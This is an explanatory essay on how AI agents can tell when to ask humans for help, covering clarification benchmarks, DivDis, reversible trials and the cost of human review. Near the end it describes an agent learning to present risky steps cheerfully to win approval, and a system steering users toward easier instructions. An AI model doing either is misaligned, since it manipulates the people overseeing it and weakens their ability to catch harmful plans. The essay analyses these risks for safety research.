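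Danesh and colleagues also looked for the cause of the poor results. Policies trained directly on the test tasks did substantially better in 10 environments, which suggests that comparing a single score with a threshold is too simple a way to decide. Letting those policies see the raw input as well as the agent's internal features helped in 15 environments. An agent trained only to act alone apparently learns little that helps it recognize when it needs help.

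A developer can't tune a trigger on situations that haven't happened yet, so Danesh and colleagues propose rehearsing on familiar tasks, with a poorly trained copy of the agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the mentor. The trigger that works best in rehearsal goes into the real test. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. But the poorly trained copy should be about as bad at the familiar tasks as the real agent will be at the new ones. Someone therefore has to estimate how badly the agent will do, which is hard if the new task is open-ended research.

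The mentors in YRC-Bench were also programs that never got tired, and each request carried the same penalty. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that real experts vary more and that the burden of interrupting them depends on the circumstances.

### Hypotheses trained to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tested disagreement directly in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In their main example, the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that goes by the animal and one that goes by the background would both get every training picture right, but they would disagree about a cow in a desert. A label for one such picture is therefore enough to choose between them.

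Their method, DivDis, has three steps:

1. Train a neural network with several outputs, called heads, each of which has to fit the labeled examples. Each head is a hypothesis.
2. At the same time, train the heads to give statistically independent answers on unlabeled pictures from the new setting.
3. Ask a person to label the pictures on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets the most of them right.

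The second step uses independence because two heads can disagree every time without differing in any useful way. Suppose each head says "cow" half the time. If they always agree, their mutual information, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other, is ln(2), or about 0.69. It is also 0.69 if they always disagree, because both must be using the same feature. It is zero if they agree exactly half the time, which would happen if one head used the animal, the other used the background, and the new pictures mixed animals and backgrounds evenly.

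In one test, the training pictures showed every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a method handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two separately trained models scored 34.8%. Adding the third step, in which a person's labels choose the better model, raised this only to 36.0%, because both models had learned the same shortcut. DivDis scored 82.4%. This is good experimental evidence for the earlier argument that a hundred hypotheses can be no safer than one if they all depend on the same wrong feature.

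DivDis also needed few labels. With four, it beat two other methods that had 128. It did less well on a set of celebrity photographs, where its accuracy was 55% on the group it handled worst. A rival method scored 81% on the same measure when its designers could tune it on labels that identified the groups, and 41% when they couldn't.

Pagliardini and colleagues proposed a similar method in the same year that trains the hypotheses one after another. Both methods need unlabeled examples of the new setting, so, like Armstrong's proposal for choosing hypotheses, they are little help with an invention that doesn't exist yet. DivDis also stops asking once it has picked a head, so unlike a deferring system, it doesn't keep checking for new ambiguities.

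### Do language-model agents ask?

Language models can ask questions in plain words, and most tests of this involve uncertainty about what the user wants. This uncertainty is closer to disagreement than to novelty, since a request's familiarity doesn't determine whether its meaning is clear. Microsoft's *Pattern 10A* advises designers to list several probable interpretations for the user, and to consider not interrupting when the system's confidence is high. The second suggestion is weak when a system is confident but wrong, as the CoinRun agent was when it jumped over the coin.

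*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rates a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. Suppose an agent has eight equally likely interpretations of a request. A question that separates four from the other four removes one bit of uncertainty, while one that separates a single interpretation from the other seven removes 0.54 bits on average. By this measure the agent should ask the first question. But the second question is more important if the single interpretation is the one in which the user still needs the files the agent is about to delete. A safe trigger must depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do as well as how likely it is.

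Models often don't ask for clarification unless told to. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) gave coding models summaries of 500 software problems with details left out, and found that the models did not ask about the missing details unless explicitly instructed to. An agent can also ask too often, so *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) mixes complete and incomplete tasks and scores agents on whether they can tell them apart.

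In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed different kinds of information from 48 computer tasks. They ran five models with four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and memory), for 20,160 runs in total. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and obeyed all the user's rules, including any the researchers had removed from the instructions.

| Information removed | Finished the task | Obeyed the rules | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered its requests (estimate) |
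|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Where to find inputs and other context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents often stopped and asked when the goal was missing. When the rules were missing, they finished as many tasks as before but broke a rule each time they finished one. The agents received no replies, so the last column is based on the assumption that an answer would have made them as successful as agents with full instructions. On that assumption, a gain of 3.2 points means they asked in only about 4% of the runs with missing rules.

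A careful human assistant might have asked whether any of the data was off limits, though it is a little unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule that nobody told it about. The agents probably didn't ask because instructions that lack a rule can still look complete, whereas a missing goal is obvious. A disagreement trigger wouldn't help if none of the agent's hypotheses included the rule. The missing-hypothesis problem here affects permissions, which a safety measure most needs to get right.

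How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over all the incomplete tasks, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. A developer could therefore change how often an agent asks without retraining the model, though more questions would not help much if they were still about the wrong things.

### Asking at the right time

Missing information helps an agent more when it arrives early. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from tasks and then supplied it at a chosen point, whether or not the agent had asked. In one set of tasks with unclear goals, agents that never got the information solved 40% of the tasks at least once in three tries. Agents that got it a tenth of the way through solved 78%, compared with 80% for agents that had it from the start. The success rate fell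 to 50% when the information came 30% of the way through, and information that came 70% of the way through helped no more than none at all. Missing information about inputs stayed useful until about halfway through.

Gulati and colleagues also observed three models, all since superseded, that could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, which is too late for a question about the goal.

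In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents ask all their questions before starting work, since clients can't answer questions throughout a long project. They built 100 tasks from real freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. Another AI system with access to the full requirements played the client. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered working software in 6% of the tasks without asking, 49% after asking and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start, so asking closed 62% of the gap. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 67% of the tasks after asking.

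These large gains show that asking can restore much of the usefulness an agent would otherwise lose. But the agents were explicitly instructed to clarify the requirements, so the test measures the value of asking more than the tendency to ask. The agents also did not always understand the answers. When quizzed afterward, they were wrong about 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, depending on the model.

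Asking everything at the start works for questions about what the client wants, but not for research, where many questions only arise from earlier findings.

### What a person can answer

In all of these tests, someone had the right answer. The CoinRun mentor had practiced on levels with moved coins, and the simulated client on Upwork had the full list of requirements. In new science, there may be no one to ask. The owner of a jet-engine company can say whether the next engine should be quieter or cheaper, and can allow or forbid the use of a test stand. But it's possible that neither the owner nor the chief engineer knows whether a new kind of turbine blade will crack after 10,000 hours. A computer can check some answers that no one knows in advance, as Lean does with proofs, but it can't check whether the blade will crack.

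It therefore matters what the system asks for:

| Request | Example | What the person has to know | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label | Is this blade safe? | The answer itself | Nobody knows, or the person misunderstands what is in question |
| Approval of an unusual step | May the engine use an untested alloy? | Whether the step is acceptable, given its likely effects | The step has effects that nobody foresaw |
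| Approval of a small reversible trial | May one blade run on the test stand for ten hours? | Whether people can stop the trial and undo its effects | The harm appears later or only at full scale |

Even when a person knows the subject and labels every example correctly, the labels may not fix the system's mistake. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* returns to the tank classifier, which had learned to recognize sunny weather instead of tanks. If the classifier asked about the cases it found most doubtful, it might show the user random patterns of medium brightness. The user, with no idea what was going on, would label them all "not tanks", and the classifier would learn that a tank has to be very bright. The labels would only make the wrong concept more precise. The system should instead look for a second plausible concept and ask which of the two the user meant, for instance by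 showing a tank on a cloudy day.

DivDis does roughly this, because its questions come from disagreement between concepts. An uncertainty trigger selects doubtful cases near the boundary of one concept, so it would produce the random patterns.

### Flagging one step

A system can ask for help with only part of a plan. As noted earlier, Yudkowsky suggests that it flag the unusual steps and carry out the rest. If three steps of a 100-step plan are unusual, a person has to read only those three, and the system can go ahead with any of the other 97 that don't depend on the person's answers.

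Yudkowsky describes two versions of the task. In one, the system makes the best plan it can find and then reports the unusual steps. But a strong optimizer may produce a plan that is unusual almost everywhere, so the report no longer narrows down what the user has to check. In the other, the system looks for a plan with few unusual steps, which saves the user time but may mean giving up a better plan.

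Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* suggests fixed occasions when an AI should check with the user. In its example, an AI that has to paint cars pink should check before it develops new technology or takes control of new resources. This rule also responds to novelty, but it is much narrower than a general test of familiarity. The AI would have to ask before building a self-replicating paint machine, but not before using an untried shade of pink.

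Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* describes another trigger, in which the system flags anything it expects to happen that the user does not. Suppose a user asks for a cure for a cancer, and the system's plan would remove the tumor but kill the patient. The system can flag this if it predicts that the patient will die and that the user expects otherwise, even if it doesn't know that killing the patient is bad. Because this trigger compares the system's expectations with the user's, instead of comparing two hypotheses inside the system, it could catch some mistakes about what people want that the system's hypotheses share. It can't help if the system and the user both wrongly expect the patient to live.

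### Small trials that people can undo

The system can ask an engineer whether it may make ten grams of a new alloy and heat them, rather than whether the alloy will work. The engineer probably doesn't know whether it will work but can judge whether heating ten grams in a closed furnace is safe. Running the trial then gives the system a label for whether the alloy works, which no person could have provided.

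Yudkowsky's list of open problems includes a related idea, an "abortable" plan, which people can turn into a low-impact plan fairly quickly at any time. If the AI has released nanomachines, those have to stop too, so switching off the AI is not enough. A trial in a furnace is easy to abort, but a field trial of a plant that spreads its own seeds may not be.

Small trials can also mislead. A tank that is ten times as wide, long and high holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has 100 times as much surface. If a reaction gives off heat, each liter in the larger tank has a tenth as much surface through which to lose it, so a mixture that stays cool in a flask can explode in a factory. It is sensible to increase the size in stages and ask again at each one. Going from one liter to 1,000 liters in tenfold steps takes three further requests, each based on the results of the previous stage.

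Delayed harm is harder to handle because a six-month trial can't reveal damage that takes a year to appear, and waiting longer reduces the usefulness the trial was meant to preserve. If no reversible trial is possible, as with the spread of a new virus, refusing may be the only safe policy.

### An hour a day for each agent

Even easy questions take up people's time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent asks 20 questions a day, and each question takes a person three minutes to answer. Answering them all would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people working eight hours each, assuming that the questions arrive evenly and nobody takes a break.

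If an agent asks 20 questions a day and each takes three minutes to answer, it uses an hour of human time a day. If the agent does work that would take a person eight hours, the company still gets eight hours of work for each hour spent answering, so this could easily be worthwhile. The time each answer takes matters more than the number of agents. Asking whether a user prefers blue or green may take far less than three minutes of their time, but an expert could need three hours to judge a new reactor design. Twenty questions like that a day would take 60 hours, or more than seven experts for each agent. A company could hire that many experts for a handful of agents but not for 1,000.

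Many of the questions might be the same. If the 20,000 daily questions include only 2,000 different ones, and the company shares each answer among all the agents, 13 people could do the work of 125. A wrong answer would also reach all the agents, so the company would need to check shared answers more carefully than answers that go to only one.

Waiting for an answer can take longer than giving one. An agent that asks a question at 6 p.m. and gets a reply at 9 a.m. has waited 15 hours for an answer that took three minutes to give. In the meantime, it can work on any parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. But if every step depends on the last, 20 such questions could add a month to a project, even though answering them takes an hour in total.

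### Weaknesses of checking by users

Yudkowsky warns of a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", where the system is almost always right but occasionally very wrong, and the user is no longer alert. Suppose one in 20,000 of the decisions in the staffing example is disastrous. Each of the 125 people would see one about every 125 working days, after approving nearly 20,000 harmless ones. Users of coding agents have been quick to start approving everything, and most had seen far fewer prompts than that.

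Users may also be tempted to skip the check when the system is right only 99% of the time, rather than 99.999999%. At 20,000 decisions a day, a system that is right 99% of the time makes 200 wrong decisions daily, while one that is right 99.999999% of the time makes about one in 14 years. Either system would seem reliable to someone who looked at ten decisions and found nothing wrong.

The system may also influence the answers. In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky points out that a system whose success depends on its users has a default incentive to change what they do, because it can expect to succeed more often if they give it easier instructions. Even without malice, an agent rewarded in training for finished tasks will tend to learn to describe risky steps cheerfully if cheerful descriptions get approved more often. A developer could reduce this by rewarding accurate descriptions separately,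 or by having another system describe the steps.

Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* requires that a user who is suspicious of a plan can investigate it, asking further questions to confirm that it is acceptable. That is sensible, but three minutes per request then looks too low. If each question leads to two more, one request turns into 63 questions after five rounds, which would take more than three hours at three minutes each.

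In the discussion under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano argued that involving humans in every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical. People might need AI advice to answer a system's questions, and the advising systems would have questions too. Christiano suggested an agent that predicts what the user would say, acts on the prediction and consults the user only with a small probability. Consulting people on 1% of the questions would cut the 1,000 hours of answers to 10.

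Yudkowsky objected that a powerful search might find a proposal that would kill the user but that the user would approve by mistake, so an accurate prediction of approval could still lead to disaster. Christiano thought prediction errors would mostly be harmless, because a system doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that people won't give instructions that get them killed.

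Christiano's proposal is more convincing for preferences and permissions than for facts about new designs. A system could learn to predict most of what people like and allow, because there is plenty of evidence about both, and ask people only about the doubtful cases. For the turbine blade, it could at best predict the chief engineer's guess, and the company would still have to run the blade on the test stand.
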